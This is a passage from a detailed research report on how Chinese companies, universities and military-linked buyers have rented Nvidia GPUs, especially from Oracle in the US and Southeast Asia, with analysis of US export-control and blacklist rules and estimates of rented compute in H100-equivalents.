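The Wire China found that at least 23 of Nvidia's Chinese partner companies had won bids to supply organisations on the US Entity List, but the procurement records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products.

### Later tender studies

Since the August 2024 article, journalists and researchers have examined far more records. Most of this work is about chip purchases, but rentals appear regularly, mostly from Chinese suppliers.

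For *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), McFaul and Bresnick, two analysts at the research centre CSET, reviewed thousands of AI-related documents that the Chinese military had published over three years. They found that military buyers who wanted American computing power most often asked for the chips themselves, but several requested cloud access instead. In July 2024, one unit sought 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer (a core-hour is one processor core running for one hour) and required that the supplier could also provide V100 (an older Nvidia chip) or A100 GPUs. McFaul and Bresnick write that they could not assess from these documents how much American hardware the military uses.

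WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, analysed more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025. The largest rental in its report announcement, *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), is a 20-million-yuan agreement for the military's Joint Logistics Support Force to rent GPU time from Paratera, a Chinese company. The agreement is worth 100 times as much as Shenzhen University's AWS account. According to WireScreen, the GPUs stay in a data centre in China and the military sends its jobs there.

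Paratera appears to be the same company as Beijing Parallel Technology, which won Tsinghua's 2023 tender, since "parallel technology" is a literal translation of Paratera's Chinese name. If so, the most likely host for Tsinghua's A100s is also a data centre in China, though a company that resells computing power may use several data centres.

The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) notes that WireScreen's records show suppliers agreeing to deliver chips but don't confirm that the chips were delivered. The newspaper adds that, according to the report, research institutes linked to the military increasingly rented chips from commercial data centres.

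Chinese universities later issued tenders to rent newer chips. In December 2025, the cyberspace security school at Beihang University, which has a history of defence research, sought a supplier to rent it H200-level computing power. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that at least seven universities supporting the military or the defence industry were seeking H200s, some by renting. It found no sign of large quantities and could not tell whether any of the seven had obtained access.

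One of the seven was Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. In November 2026, Baptista reported that records showed its cybersecurity school had awarded two contracts in January, for 441,700 and 441,000 yuan, each for seven months' access to servers with eight H200s. The school wanted to fine-tune models, or train existing ones further for a particular purpose, and to train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. In April, another institute at the university ordered 375,000 yuan of computing services with at least 24 A100s for engineering simulations.

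The H200 contracts can be put to the same price test as SUSTech's. If each covered one server running continuously, the university paid about $1.50 per GPU-hour, and if a contract covered more servers, it paid less. *AquiLLM* lists AWS's on-demand price in September 2026 as $6.88 for the older H100, and the price at RunPod, a smaller specialist, as $1.99 to $3.49. A seven-month commitment would normally bring a discount, but probably not one large enough to lower AWS's price to $1.50 for a better chip. The suppliers were little-known Chinese technology companies, and Baptista found little information in the records about where the servers were located.

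## What is known about ByteDance's rental of Nvidia chips from Oracle?

Public information about ByteDance's business with Oracle comes from insiders, property deals and company filings. The Information reported in June 2024 that ByteDance was renting Nvidia chips from Oracle for use inside the United States. That rental is fairly well supported, but its size is not public. Analysts also believe that ByteDance became the main user of Oracle's GPUs in Southeast Asia. They may well be right, but this is an inference, and no published contract confirms it.

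### What the two sources described

Anissa Gardizy, who wrote the article, cited two people with knowledge of the rental and said it was for AI computing. Engadget's *TikTok's AI efforts reportedly exploit loopholes to use premium Nvidia chips* adds, from the same article, that the chips were H100s in servers in the US and that ByteDance used them to train AI models. The reporting therefore identifies the customer, the owner of the chips, the country and the stage of the deal, which is more than the Financial Times could report about iFlytek.

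Neither Engadget nor DCD, a data-centre trade publication that also covered the article, gives the number of chips, the price or the contract length, so the rental they describe could involve a few hundred H100s or many thousands.

An Nvidia spokesperson told The Information that the company supports "new AI data centers in the US" but, according to DCD, did not address ByteDance's access to Nvidia's chips through Oracle. Neither outlet reports a reply from Oracle or ByteDance.

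It is also unclear which models ByteDance was training. TikTok was already a large Oracle customer under Project Texas, a programme in which Oracle stores American users' data to keep it from ByteDance. Engadget describes that programme as central to the arrangement. ByteDance may therefore have used the H100s mostly for TikTok's American business, for example to train the system that recommends videos. It may also have trained general-purpose models, like the ones behind its Chinese chatbot Doubao. Training general-purpose models would matter much more for the chip controls.

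The two may not have been clearly separated in practice. Former ByteDance employees have called Project Texas "largely cosmetic" and said that the American staff regularly worked closely with managers in Beijing. People at American cloud providers and a former Nvidia employee told The Information that it could be difficult to stop ByteDance from sending finished models to its headquarters in China, but none of them is quoted as saying that the company had done so.

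### Why the American location mattered

Export controls did not apply to this arrangement because it involved no export. Nvidia sold the H100s to an American company for use in an American data centre. The chips stayed there while ByteDance used them over a network, and BIS did not treat this remote use as an export.

For the same rental in Malaysia, the chips would first have had to leave the United States. An American cloud company did not need a licence to ship H100s to Malaysia for its own use, but BIS could have started requiring one because the shipment was an export. Renting in the United States was therefore safer for a Chinese customer worried only about export law.

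Besides export law, ByteDance had reason to worry about US intelligence collection, which Tan suggests leads Chinese companies to avoid American data centres. But ByteDance had less to lose than most, since Oracle already held the data of TikTok's American users. The bigger danger to its American operations was a law passed by Congress and signed by President Biden in April 2024, which required TikTok's Chinese owners to sell the app or face a ban in the United States.

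### China Telecom, Alibaba and Tencent

China Telecom sought a similar deal from other cloud providers, but there is no sign that it got one. Two small American providers turned down both China Telecom and ByteDance, so ByteDance must have tried companies other than Oracle. Perhaps Oracle could not supply enough chips, or perhaps ByteDance was still comparing providers when it asked the smaller companies.

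Alibaba and Tencent, which run large cloud businesses of their own, discussed with Nvidia how they might obtain its chips for data centres they would operate themselves in the United States, according to a single person involved in the talks. Engadget calls these "similar arrangements", but unlike ByteDance's rental from Oracle, they would not have involved an American cloud company. Alibaba or Tencent would have controlled the machines and could have rented them to others.

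The plan would probably have been legal, since the chips would not have left the United States. The Information pointed out that a ban on American cloud companies serving Chinese customers would not have stopped it. DCD notes that Nvidia's spokesperson did not address these talks either. The accounts describe discussions but no purchase, so they show only that the Chinese side was interested and that Nvidia was somewhat willing to listen.

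### What Oracle told its investors

Oracle made its most direct statement about TikTok as a customer in its annual report of June 2024, the same month as Gardizy's article. It warned that the new law would make it unlawful to provide internet hosting services to TikTok unless the app's owners took certain steps. If Oracle could not provide those services or quickly find another use for the capacity, it wrote, "our revenues and profits would be adversely impacted". Ford (2024) quotes the passage in *Creators aren't the only ones to lose out from potential TikTok ban*, a Bloomberg article that Fortune republished.

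Companies usually single out a customer in this way only when the sums are large. Kirk Materne, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, estimated that TikTok paid Oracle between $480 million and $800 million a year. Oracle's unit for renting out computing power and storage had sales of about $6.9 billion in the year to May 2024, so TikTok would have accounted for 7% to 12% of the unit's sales.

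None of this confirms the GPU rental. The warning was about hosting, which for a video app means storing and delivering enormous numbers of clips, and Materne's estimate does not separate hosting from AI training. Ford adds that Oracle had traditionally been "mute" about TikTok, leaving it off the list of cloud customers it promotes, and that Oracle did not respond to a request for comment.

By June 2026, Oracle's *Annual Report* (2026) no longer named TikTok in the corresponding passage on international business. It warned instead that rules on access to "GPU-enabled services by customers in certain jurisdictions" could limit what Oracle can lease to them or host for them. Lawyers write such passages broadly, and this one does not mention China. But the 2024 version had no such warning, and Oracle would have had little reason to add one if such rules could not affect any of its customers.

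### Oracle's sites in Malaysia and Indonesia

Oracle announced in October 2024 that it planned to spend over $6.5 billion on AI and cloud services in Malaysia. Much of the construction since then has been in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Oracle has also planned a site on Batam, a nearby Indonesian island.

Property developers build Oracle's data centres, equip them with power and cooling, and lease them to Oracle, which installs servers and rents those to customers such as ByteDance. The property press covers the leases because investors buy and sell the buildings. Oracle's contracts with its customers, which would name the users of the GPUs, are usually private.

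Two of Oracle's leases in the region are reasonably well documented. *Vantage Set to Buy Yondr Malaysia Data Centre Campus for $1.6B* (Cole, 2025) describes one in Johor, and *Oracle said to advance Indonesia cloud services plan*, a Bloomberg report in The Star from July 2025, describes one on Batam. The size of each lease is given in megawatts, the electrical power that the site can supply.

| | Johor | Batam |
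|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yondr | DayOne |
| Size | 98 megawatts | At least 120 megawatts |
| Terms | 15 years, with the rent rising 2% a year | Oracle as sole tenant |
| Progress | First 24 megawatts handed over in June 2025 | Lease planned in July 2025 |
| Main evidence | Industry sources and a company statement | Unnamed people familiar with the plan |
| User of the GPUs | Not named | Not named |

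The evidence for the Johor lease is stronger. Yondr announced that it had delivered the first phase six months early, and another data-centre company, Vantage, was in advanced talks to buy the campus for $1.6 billion. Jingwen Ong, an analyst at the data provider DC Byte, described the campus as anchored by a major customer. The length of the lease and the rent increase are less certain, since Cole reports them only as the industry's understanding.

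Bloomberg's report on Batam relied on people who asked for anonymity because the information was private. Neither Oracle nor DayOne responded to Bloomberg's questions. The report is good evidence of a plan, but not that Oracle has since switched on any GPUs there.

### Who uses the chips in Johor?

Information about ByteDance's rental of Nvidia chips from Oracle comes mainly from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centres to investors and technology companies. In *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (June 2025) called the relationship with ByteDance the most underappreciated part of Oracle's growth. They wrote that it had triggered Johor's rise as the world's second-largest AI hub.

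They "believe" that ByteDance is Oracle's largest GPU customer. They also write that it is "widely believed" that ByteDance has the use of most of Oracle's GPUs in Southeast Asia, which leaves open who believes this and why. They think ByteDance has a few sizeable deals with Oracle in the United States too, notably in Northern Virginia. If so, ByteDance added capacity in Asia without giving up its American chips.

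Part of the analysts' evidence concerns DayOne, the developer of the Batam site. DayOne used to be the international arm of the Chinese data-centre operator GDS, which still holds a stake in it. ByteDance is by far DayOne's largest customer, measured by the power customers have committed to take, and Oracle is second. As far as the analysts knew, Oracle was also DayOne's only large Western customer at the time. They had also noticed that whenever ByteDance sets up in a new area, it signs contracts with GPU cloud companies there.

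Export law makes their inference more plausible. Under the headquarters test, ByteDance would have needed a licence to install its own H100s or B200s in Malaysia, so it was easier to use chips owned by another company. Oracle could own them, leased space from the same developer, and had already rented H100s to ByteDance in the United States.

But Oracle had other reasons to build in Malaysia. Cole describes Google, Microsoft and Amazon expanding there at the same time, and nobody attributes their data centres to ByteDance. The Yondr campus does not belong to DayOne, so the overlap between DayOne's two main customers is not evidence of who uses it. SemiAnalysis tracks sites by satellite, which can show how fast a building is going up but not who uses the servers.

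Bloomberg's report on Batam also calls ByteDance DayOne's largest customer, but it credits that ranking to SemiAnalysis, so it does not independently support the claim. ByteDance and Oracle have the same landlord, but that does not show that ByteDance is a customer of Oracle's site on Batam.

ByteDance was probably a major user of Oracle's GPUs in Johor by mid-2025. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in getting this right, because its clients base investments on its analysis, and the inference is consistent with ByteDance's legal position. It is much less certain that ByteDance used most of those GPUs. Any count of "ByteDance's chips at Oracle" based on the size of Oracle's leases is an estimate of Oracle's capacity, and ByteDance's share of that capacity still has to be determined.

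### The reported $7 billion plan

At the end of 2024, The Information reported that ByteDance planned to spend as much as $7 billion in 2025 on access to Nvidia GPUs outside China. According to Tom's Hardware's *ByteDance plans to sidestep U.S. sanctions by renting Nvidia GPUs*, this was part of an AI infrastructure budget of more than $20 billion. ByteDance denied the report, but Tom's Hardware does not specify whether the company disputed the plan itself or only the amount.

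Tom's Hardware calculated that $7 billion would rent about 615,000 H100s for all of 2025, at roughly $1.30 per GPU-hour. The arithmetic is correct, but that price was one of the lowest then on offer in the United States, and Tom's Hardware doubted that so many H100s were available to rent in Asia and the Middle East. Part of the money may also have been meant for data centres and undersea cables, as the article's description of the budget is ambiguous.

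The article also wrongly states that the United States prohibited ByteDance from using American cloud services. The Information had reported six months earlier that ByteDance was renting from Oracle. If the prohibition had existed, it would have ruled out Oracle as a recipient of the money. Oracle was a plausible recipient, although the account of the plan names no supplier.

Later figures do not settle the dispute. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance spent 85 billion yuan, or about $12 billion, on Nvidia chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance to reportedly purchase $14 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. That shows ByteDance could afford a $7 billion budget. But the figure is described as spending on chips, which ByteDance adds to a stockpile it owns, and it does not show whether the company also rented chips that year.

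### Who is the customer after TikTok's restructuring?

A joint venture called TikTok USDS took over TikTok's American operations in early 2026, so ByteDance no longer owns them outright. Oracle became the venture's "Trusted Security Partner", with a central role in protecting the app from Chinese influence. More than four months after the deal closed, US Senator Edward Markey described this arrangement in a letter to Oracle and complained that the venture had disclosed little about how it was handling the risks.

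The change makes it harder to know what "TikTok's business with Oracle" refers to. Oracle now presumably hosts the American app for the joint venture, but it still rents GPUs in Malaysia to ByteDance for ByteDance's own models. The customer for the H100s of 2024 could now be either company. If the chips trained TikTok's American recommendation system, the joint venture may have taken over the contract. ByteDance would have had no reason to transfer a contract for training its general models.

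For the same reason, old and new revenue figures are not comparable. Materne's 2024 estimate may have mixed American hosting with GPU rental. A similar estimate today could include a lot of revenue from the joint venture, which would not be evidence of a Chinese company's access to chips. If SemiAnalysis is right, Oracle is also in an awkward position, because it is supposed to protect American users from ByteDance, one of its biggest cloud customers.

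There is stronger evidence that ByteDance rented chips from another provider, the British neocloud Nscale. According to Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, Nscale supplied the chips from a data centre in Norway to Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore that brought in 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for a US share listing did not mention ByteDance directly, but the connection came to light because a supporting document listed Spring as a significant customer.

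Oracle's accounts are unlikely to identify ByteDance in this way. A company normally has to tell investors when a single customer supplies a tenth or more of its revenue. No customer reached that level at Oracle in the financial years 2024 to 2026, according to *ORACLE CORP*, an online summary of the 2026 annual report. The summary's regional revenue figures add up to about $67.4 billion for the latest year, so if Oracle counts the ByteDance group as one customer, ByteDance paid it less than about $6.7 billion. Oracle could therefore have a very large GPU contract with ByteDance without having to name it. Even if Oracle published a list of customers, the name "ByteDance" might not appear, because the contract could be with a subsidiary like Spring.

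ByteDance rents chips from several suppliers, including the Malaysian cloud operator Aolani, from which it plans to rent a cluster of 36,000 B200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Its presence in Johor therefore does not prove that it rents from Oracle there.

### Tencent's lease from Oracle

The most detailed report of 2026 about Oracle and a Chinese customer concerns Tencent. In early October, people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Tencent had signed a five-year lease for about 100,000 advanced AI chips in several Oracle data centres in Southeast Asia. *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* (Dina, 2026) values the deal at about $7 billion, of which Tencent was to pay about 30% upfront. The deal was Tencent's largest overseas lease from an American cloud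 provider.

Two years after asking Nvidia about chips for its own data centres in the United States, Tencent had chosen to rent chips in Asia from an American owner. Tencent's executives said new computing power would go first to training larger versions of Hunyuan, its family of AI models, and then to running them. Tencent's cloud business might later rent some of it out.

Under these terms, $7 billion for 100,000 chips comes to about $1.60 per GPU-hour over five years of continuous use. Nobody can make the same calculation for ByteDance. Downing (2026), in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, puts this rate at 43% below the standard rate for an H100 and notes that neither company had named the type of chip. A very large customer that pays $2.1 billion in advance can expect a discount. The low price could also mean that some chips were older models,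 or that the reported total price or number of chips was approximate.

Tencent's accounts are consistent with a prepayment of that size. Its cash flow fell to minus 13.8 billion yuan (about $2.06 billion) in the second quarter of 2026, the first negative figure in more than a decade. The chief financial officer blamed heavy spending on AI infrastructure and prepayments for computing power. The similarity to the $2.1 billion may be a coincidence, because the reports do not give the month Tencent signed or paid.

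On 4 November, the Financial Times reported that Oracle had cancelled the lease after US officials raised concerns about it. Reuters could not immediately verify this, and Oracle, Tencent and the White House did not respond to its questions, according to Business Standard's *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026). Tencent was also under pressure at home. Senior officials from Guangdong, the province where it is based, had visited the company and urged it to support Chinese chips, according to Stan's *Oracle cancels $7B Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure, FT reports* (2026). It is unclear whether Tencent had used any of the chips by then, or what happened to the advance payment.

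If Oracle could promise to lease Tencent 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia, then its data centres there were not solely for ByteDance, at least by 2026. Some of the buildings observers had linked to ByteDance may have been meant for Tencent.

The cancellation leaves Oracle with a 15-year lease in Johor, where Tencent had signed up for five years. Oracle had said in its annual report a few months earlier that its data centre leases typically do not match the length of its customers' contracts, and that it might be unable to find new users for the space on acceptable terms. Neither Business Standard nor Stan mentions whether US officials also raised concerns about Oracle's contracts with ByteDance.

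## Who were the customers, and were any on US restriction lists?

The customers in these reports range from the owner of TikTok to a vocational college in Fujian. Several were on a US government list when they looked for computing power, but before November 2026, being on either of BIS's two main lists or the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies did not bar a cloud company from renting GPUs to them. The clearest case of an Entity List organisation buying from an American cloud is Sichuan University, which bought access to AI models. None of the published cases shows the Chinese military or police renting advanced GPUs from an American provider.

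### Who wanted the chips, and what for?

Large private technology companies placed the biggest orders and had the clearest purpose. ByteDance reportedly used Oracle's H100s to train AI models, and Tencent wanted chips from Oracle to train and run its Hunyuan models. Alibaba only discussed chips for its own data centres with Nvidia.

State-linked businesses had more varied aims. China Telecom's purpose is unknown, but it has a cloud subsidiary, Tianyi Cloud, so it may have wanted to rent the chips to others. The car maker Changan wanted to build OpenAI's models into its own systems. The China Coal Research Institute and China National Knowledge Infrastructure, which runs the country's largest academic database, both asked for A100s.

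The other eight buyers in the 2024 tenders were universities, colleges and research institutes. Reuters gives a purpose for only five of the 11 tender buyers. Of the seven that asked for A100s or H100s, only the Fujian college has a known purpose, and AWS denies that the college's account used restricted chips. The public record doesn't show whether SUSTech used its rented server for civilian or military work.

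Washington had blacklisted two of the companies in these reports, iFlytek and SenseTime, over surveillance. iFlytek rented A100s to train its models, according to two employees, while SenseTime's reported deals were hardware purchases. CSIS writes that the US government blacklisted iFlytek for helping China monitor Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

### The Entity List and the Unverified List

BIS first published the Entity List in 1997 to warn exporters about organisations that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programmes. It has since widened the grounds for listing to include other activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Licensing terms vary by entry. Exporters need a licence to supply USTC with any item covered by the export regulations, and BIS refuses applications by default. The same items require a licence for Sichuan University, but BIS decides those applications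 case by case.

The licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers of items within a country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirms in its *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025) that American companies may deal with listed organisations, but warns that transactions "of any nature" with them carry a red flag, meaning the company should proceed with caution. A cloud provider therefore needed a licence to ship USTC even an ordinary server, but not to rent it time on a server with A100s. In October 2022, BIS added licence requirements for 28 organisations already on the list, including iFlytek. These also covered items rather than cloud access, so iFlytek could continue renting.

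BIS warns that a company acting as a front for a listed organisation is probably breaking the law if it arranges a deal that the organisation could not make itself. But a listed university could rent GPUs openly, so using an intermediary did not evade a ban, though it could keep the provider from learning who the customer was.

The milder Unverified List names foreign parties whose trustworthiness BIS has not been able to confirm, often because it could not carry out an end-use check, an inspection of how a buyer uses exported goods. Exporters must take extra compliance steps before shipping to them. BIS does not keep an organisation on both lists at once, according to its *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022). The Unverified List also concerns exports, so it did not prevent rentals either.

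Chinese companies that were not on a US restriction list could also have trouble buying advanced GPUs, because the headquarters test introduced in 2023 applied to unlisted companies such as ByteDance as well as listed ones such as iFlytek. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains why companies later doubted that the test still applied. In January 2025, BIS moved part of the requirement into a new worldwide licensing system, and in May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce that system. Companies were unsure whether the older requirement had lapsed too, until BIS confirmed in May 2026 guidance that it had not.

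### Which customers were listed?

The table covers customers from the reported cases that appear on at least one of the three lists, or have a department that does.

| Customer | List and date | What it sought | American cloud provider identified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| iFlytek | Entity List, 2019 | A100 rental | No |
| SenseTime | Entity List, 2019; Pentagon list, January 2025 or earlier | Chips to own | No |
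| Northwestern Polytechnical University | Entity List, 2001 | H200 and A100 rental | No |
| Sichuan University | Entity List, 2012 | OpenAI models | Yes, Microsoft |
| USTC | Entity List, May 2024 | A100 rental | No |
| SUSTech | Unverified List, February 2022, for one department | A100 rental by another department | No |
| Tencent | Pentagon list, January 2025 | Lease of about 100,000 AI chips | Yes, Oracle, which reportedly cancelled |
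| China Telecom | Pentagon list, January 2025 or earlier | Nvidia chips through the cloud | Two small providers, which declined |
| Alibaba | Pentagon list, June 2026 | Chips for its own data centres | No |

USTC was not yet on the Entity List when its Suzhou institute asked for 500 servers in March 2024, or when the supplier appeared in the records in April. BIS added the university effective 9 May. *Additions of Entities to the Entity List* (2024), the official notice, cites USTC's efforts to acquire American items for quantum technology and its involvement in China's nuclear programme, but does not mention rented GPUs.

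It is unclear whether the listing covers the Suzhou institute, because the entry does not name it and gives only addresses in Hefei. According to BIS's FAQs, a listing applies to an organisation and its branches wherever they operate, but does not automatically extend to legally separate affiliates, so coverage depends on the institute's legal form. Either way, a rental still running on 9 May could have continued.

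Reuters mentions USTC's place on the Entity List but not Sichuan University's. The University of Georgia's *Export Control* page dates Sichuan University's entry to 19 September 2012. Iowa State University's *Universities on Lists of Parties of Concern*, a similar table with additions from December 2020, still includes it. Unless BIS removed it after that, Sichuan University was on the Entity List when it bought access to OpenAI models on Azure in 2024. Under BIS's published reasoning, that purchase needed no licence.

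Northwestern Polytechnical University had been on the list for almost 25 years when it awarded its H200 rental contracts in January 2026.

At SUSTech, the listed department is Mechanical and Energy Engineering, but the Computer Science department rented the server. Calling SUSTech a "listed university" would be misleading, at least for this contract.

### The Pentagon's list

The Pentagon publishes a separate list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States, called the 1260H list after the section of the 2021 defence act that requires it. According to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), the definition is broad enough to include a company merely affiliated with certain government bodies, or one that contributes to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of joining civilian industry to its defence effort.

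Tencent joined the Pentagon's list in January 2025, according to Caixin Global's *Pentagon Blacklists Alibaba, Baidu and BYD Over Alleged Military Ties* (2026). The Pentagon added Alibaba on 8 June 2026. It had posted a version naming Alibaba in February but withdrew it minutes later without explanation, Fortune (2026) reported. The June update also added Tianyi Cloud; China Telecom was already listed. ByteDance, iFlytek, USTC and the car maker Changan are not on the list, but Changan US R&D Center, presumably Changan's American research arm, is.

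Being on the Department of Defense's list of Chinese military companies is weak evidence that a company uses rented GPUs for military work, because the stated grounds for listing are thin. *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) lists Tencent only for being "indirectly affiliated with the PLA" and China Telecom for being state-owned. Its entry for Alibaba cites ties to the industry ministry and the agency that supervises state-owned companies, but doesn't mention the military itself. *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026) reports that Alibaba strongly rejects the label and that Tencent has asked to be removed.

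Being on the list originally only damaged a company's reputation, but Congress has since added restrictions. Since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon may not sign, renew or extend procurement contracts with listed companies or companies they control. From 30 June 2027, it may not buy goods or services that include those companies' goods or services, except components. It also may not contract with companies that use the same lobbyists as a listed company.

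These restrictions concern the Pentagon's own suppliers and don't forbid American companies to sell to Tencent. Mondaq's *US Department of War Expands Section 1260H List* (2026) stresses that the list is not comparable to the Treasury's main sanctions list, which bars Americans from nearly all dealings with those on it. Tencent had been on the Pentagon's list for about 21 months when the Financial Times reported its lease from Oracle, but the list itself did not prohibit the deal.

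### Did American clouds serve the Chinese military or police?

*The U.S. keeps warning about China's surveillance tech threat* (Burke, Kang and Tau, 2025), an Associated Press article, discusses Chinese companies' use of AWS and Azure abroad to train AI models, but does not name any that rented GPUs.

The article's two examples from procurement records concern other services. SDIC Contech, a state-owned technology company, sought data analytics on AWS and Azure. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a government-backed institute that works on encryption and other sensitive technologies, sought $280,000 worth of access to OpenAI models on Azure, about ten times what Shenzhen University paid for its AWS account. OpenAI replied that it does not support access from China and that Microsoft's policies govern Azure.

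The customer most closely linked to the police is Landasoft, a Shanghai company whose software helped the authorities in Xinjiang decide whom to detain. Landasoft opened accounts with AWS and Azure in 2018, hoping to offer more cloud services to police clients, according to leaked emails described in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025). AWS said Landasoft used its services very little, for a short time, and not for the software used in the Xinjiang crackdown. Microsoft said Landasoft had signed up through a self-service portal, which Microsoft closed in 2021, and that any Landasoft data had been deleted.

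The emails are good evidence that a police contractor had accounts with American cloud providers, but they don't show that any police force ran its systems there. The accounts predate the chip controls by four years, and Kang does not mention GPUs.

China's two largest surveillance companies, Dahua and Hikvision, have been under US sanctions since 2019. Both use AWS to offer networked surveillance outside China, according to marketing material Burke and colleagues found on the companies' websites. Hikvision also advertises a video platform that customers can run on Azure, though Microsoft denies providing services to Hikvision. The evidence for both companies concerns video services for customers abroad, not GPU rental by Chinese security forces.

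The recorded military rentals, such as the one from Paratera, appear to involve suppliers in China, and CSET's analysts did not identify an American provider for the military units that asked for cloud access. This is unsurprising, since a military unit has even more reason than a private company to avoid exposure to US intelligence.

An indirect route is more plausible, in which a civilian university could do defence research on an American cloud and buy access through an intermediary. Shenzhen University's AWS account would fit, because the university bought it through a reseller and its project is unknown. But these facts also fit ordinary academic research, and nothing in the tender suggests a link to the military.

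## How much computing power was rented from US providers?

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power Chinese customers have rented from American providers. The one fairly firm purchase in the tender records, Shenzhen University's AWS account, would have paid for about a quarter of one H100 for a year. Tencent signed a five-year lease for about 100,000 of Oracle's chips, but Oracle reportedly cancelled it. ByteDance's business with Oracle may be larger, but there are only indirect estimates of its size. Analysts estimate that all Chinese rental abroad in 2026 amounts to very roughly one million H100s' worth of computing power, but no published figure separates out the American providers' share.

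### A common unit for different chips

Counting chips is misleading when one customer rents A100s, which Nvidia released in 2020, and another rents B200s, which are about eight times as fast. Analysts therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents, usually with a method from the research group Epoch AI. According to the group's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the method divides a chip's theoretical maximum number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion.

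An A100 performs 624 trillion operations per second, so it counts as 0.315 of an H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from a newsletter on Chinese technology, uses the same method and counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s.

| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Chips needed to match 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| H20, a slower chip Nvidia made for China | 0.15 | About 6,700 |
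| A100 | 0.315 | About 3,200 |
| H100 | 1 | 1,000 |
| B200 | About 2.5 | About 400 |

The TPP score in the US export rules measures nearly the same thing, so regulators' figures convert easily. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) gives the licence threshold in the November 2026 rule as 12 million units of TPP. That equals roughly 750 H100s.

The unit measures only peak calculating speed. The H20 counts as 0.15 units, but ChinaTalk says it is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models because of its high memory bandwidth. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where calculating speed is usually the limit. The conversion therefore suits the rentals from Oracle, since ByteDance and Tencent reportedly wanted chips mainly for training.

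H100-equivalents also don't measure how long the chips were rented. A thousand H100s rented for a day provide much less computing than ten rented for a year. Small purchases are easiest to compare with one H100 running all year, which provides 8,760 GPU-hours.

### The reported cases on one scale

The table lists the cases with a named American provider, followed by three A100 tenders whose host is unknown. An empty cell means the reports give no figure. The last column rates the strength of the evidence that the customer rented advanced GPUs from an American company.

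| Customer and provider | Chips | H100-equivalents | Duration | Money | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University, AWS | A100s and H100s | | | $28,000 | Fairly high |
| Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College, AWS | A100s, according to the tender | | | $11,900 | Low, since AWS denies it |
| Zhejiang Lab, AWS | | | | $26,000 budgeted | Very low, since the lab says it did not buy |
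| ByteDance, Oracle in the United States | H100s | | | | Fairly high |
| ByteDance, Oracle in Southeast Asia | | | | | Moderate |
| Tencent, Oracle in Southeast Asia | About 100,000, type not named | 100,000 if H100s, 250,000 if B200s | Five years | About $7 billion | Fairly high for the signing, unknown for any use |
| Unnamed Chinese companies, Google and Microsoft | A100s and H100s | | | | Good for the offers, low for any particular rental |
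| USTC's Suzhou institute, host unknown | 4,000 A100s | 1,260 | | | Low |
| Tsinghua University, host unknown | 80 or more A100s | 25 or more | | Almost $70,000 | Low |
| SUSTech, host unknown | 8 A100s | 2.5 | Four months | $27,400 | Low |

Shenzhen University could have rented the equivalent of about a quarter of an H100 for a year, whether it chose A100s or H100s. Its budget would have covered 6,830 A100-hours, equivalent to about 2,150 H100-hours, or 2,280 hours on H100s themselves. The Fujian college could have rented the equivalent of about a tenth of an H100 for a year, if it had spent its entire contract on A100s and AWS's denial were wrong.

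Tencent's lease was worth about 250,000 times as much as Shenzhen University's account. Almost none of the cases that name an American provider fall between the two, probably because of how the cases came to light. If a private Chinese start-up had rented 500 H100s from Azure, it would have published no tender and probably attracted no journalists. Osawa and Holmes did not report how much computing power Google and Microsoft offered such customers.

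USTC's request falls in that gap, and it would make up most of any total drawn from the tenders. As a rule of thumb, 10,000 H100s need about a month for a training run of 10^25 operations, so the 4,000 A100s USTC requested would need about eight months. The published details don't show how long the institute wanted them, but even one month would have given it about 400 times as much computing as Shenzhen University could buy. The chips were probably in a Chinese computing centre, so the request should not count towards the total for US providers unless new evidence turns up.

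The ByteDance rows are mostly empty, although ByteDance is probably the largest Chinese customer of any American provider. Analysts have had to estimate the missing figures from the data centers themselves.

### Estimating a data centre's chips from the outside

A data centre's electricity supply limits how many chips it can run. Leases and company statements sometimes give this supply in megawatts. Otherwise, analysts can estimate it from the cooling equipment outside the building, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat that the cooling system has to remove. They then divide the supply by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by the server and network, and convert the number of chips into H100-equivalents.

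Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) applies this method to a campus in Johor owned by DayOne, the developer whose two largest customers are ByteDance and Oracle. It estimates that on 2 October 2026 the campus had 473 megawatts of power for computing equipment and chips worth about 584,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts the capital cost at $17.9 billion. The campus would have about four-fifths of the 0.6 gigawatts of computing capacity that OpenAI disclosed using in total at the end of 2024.

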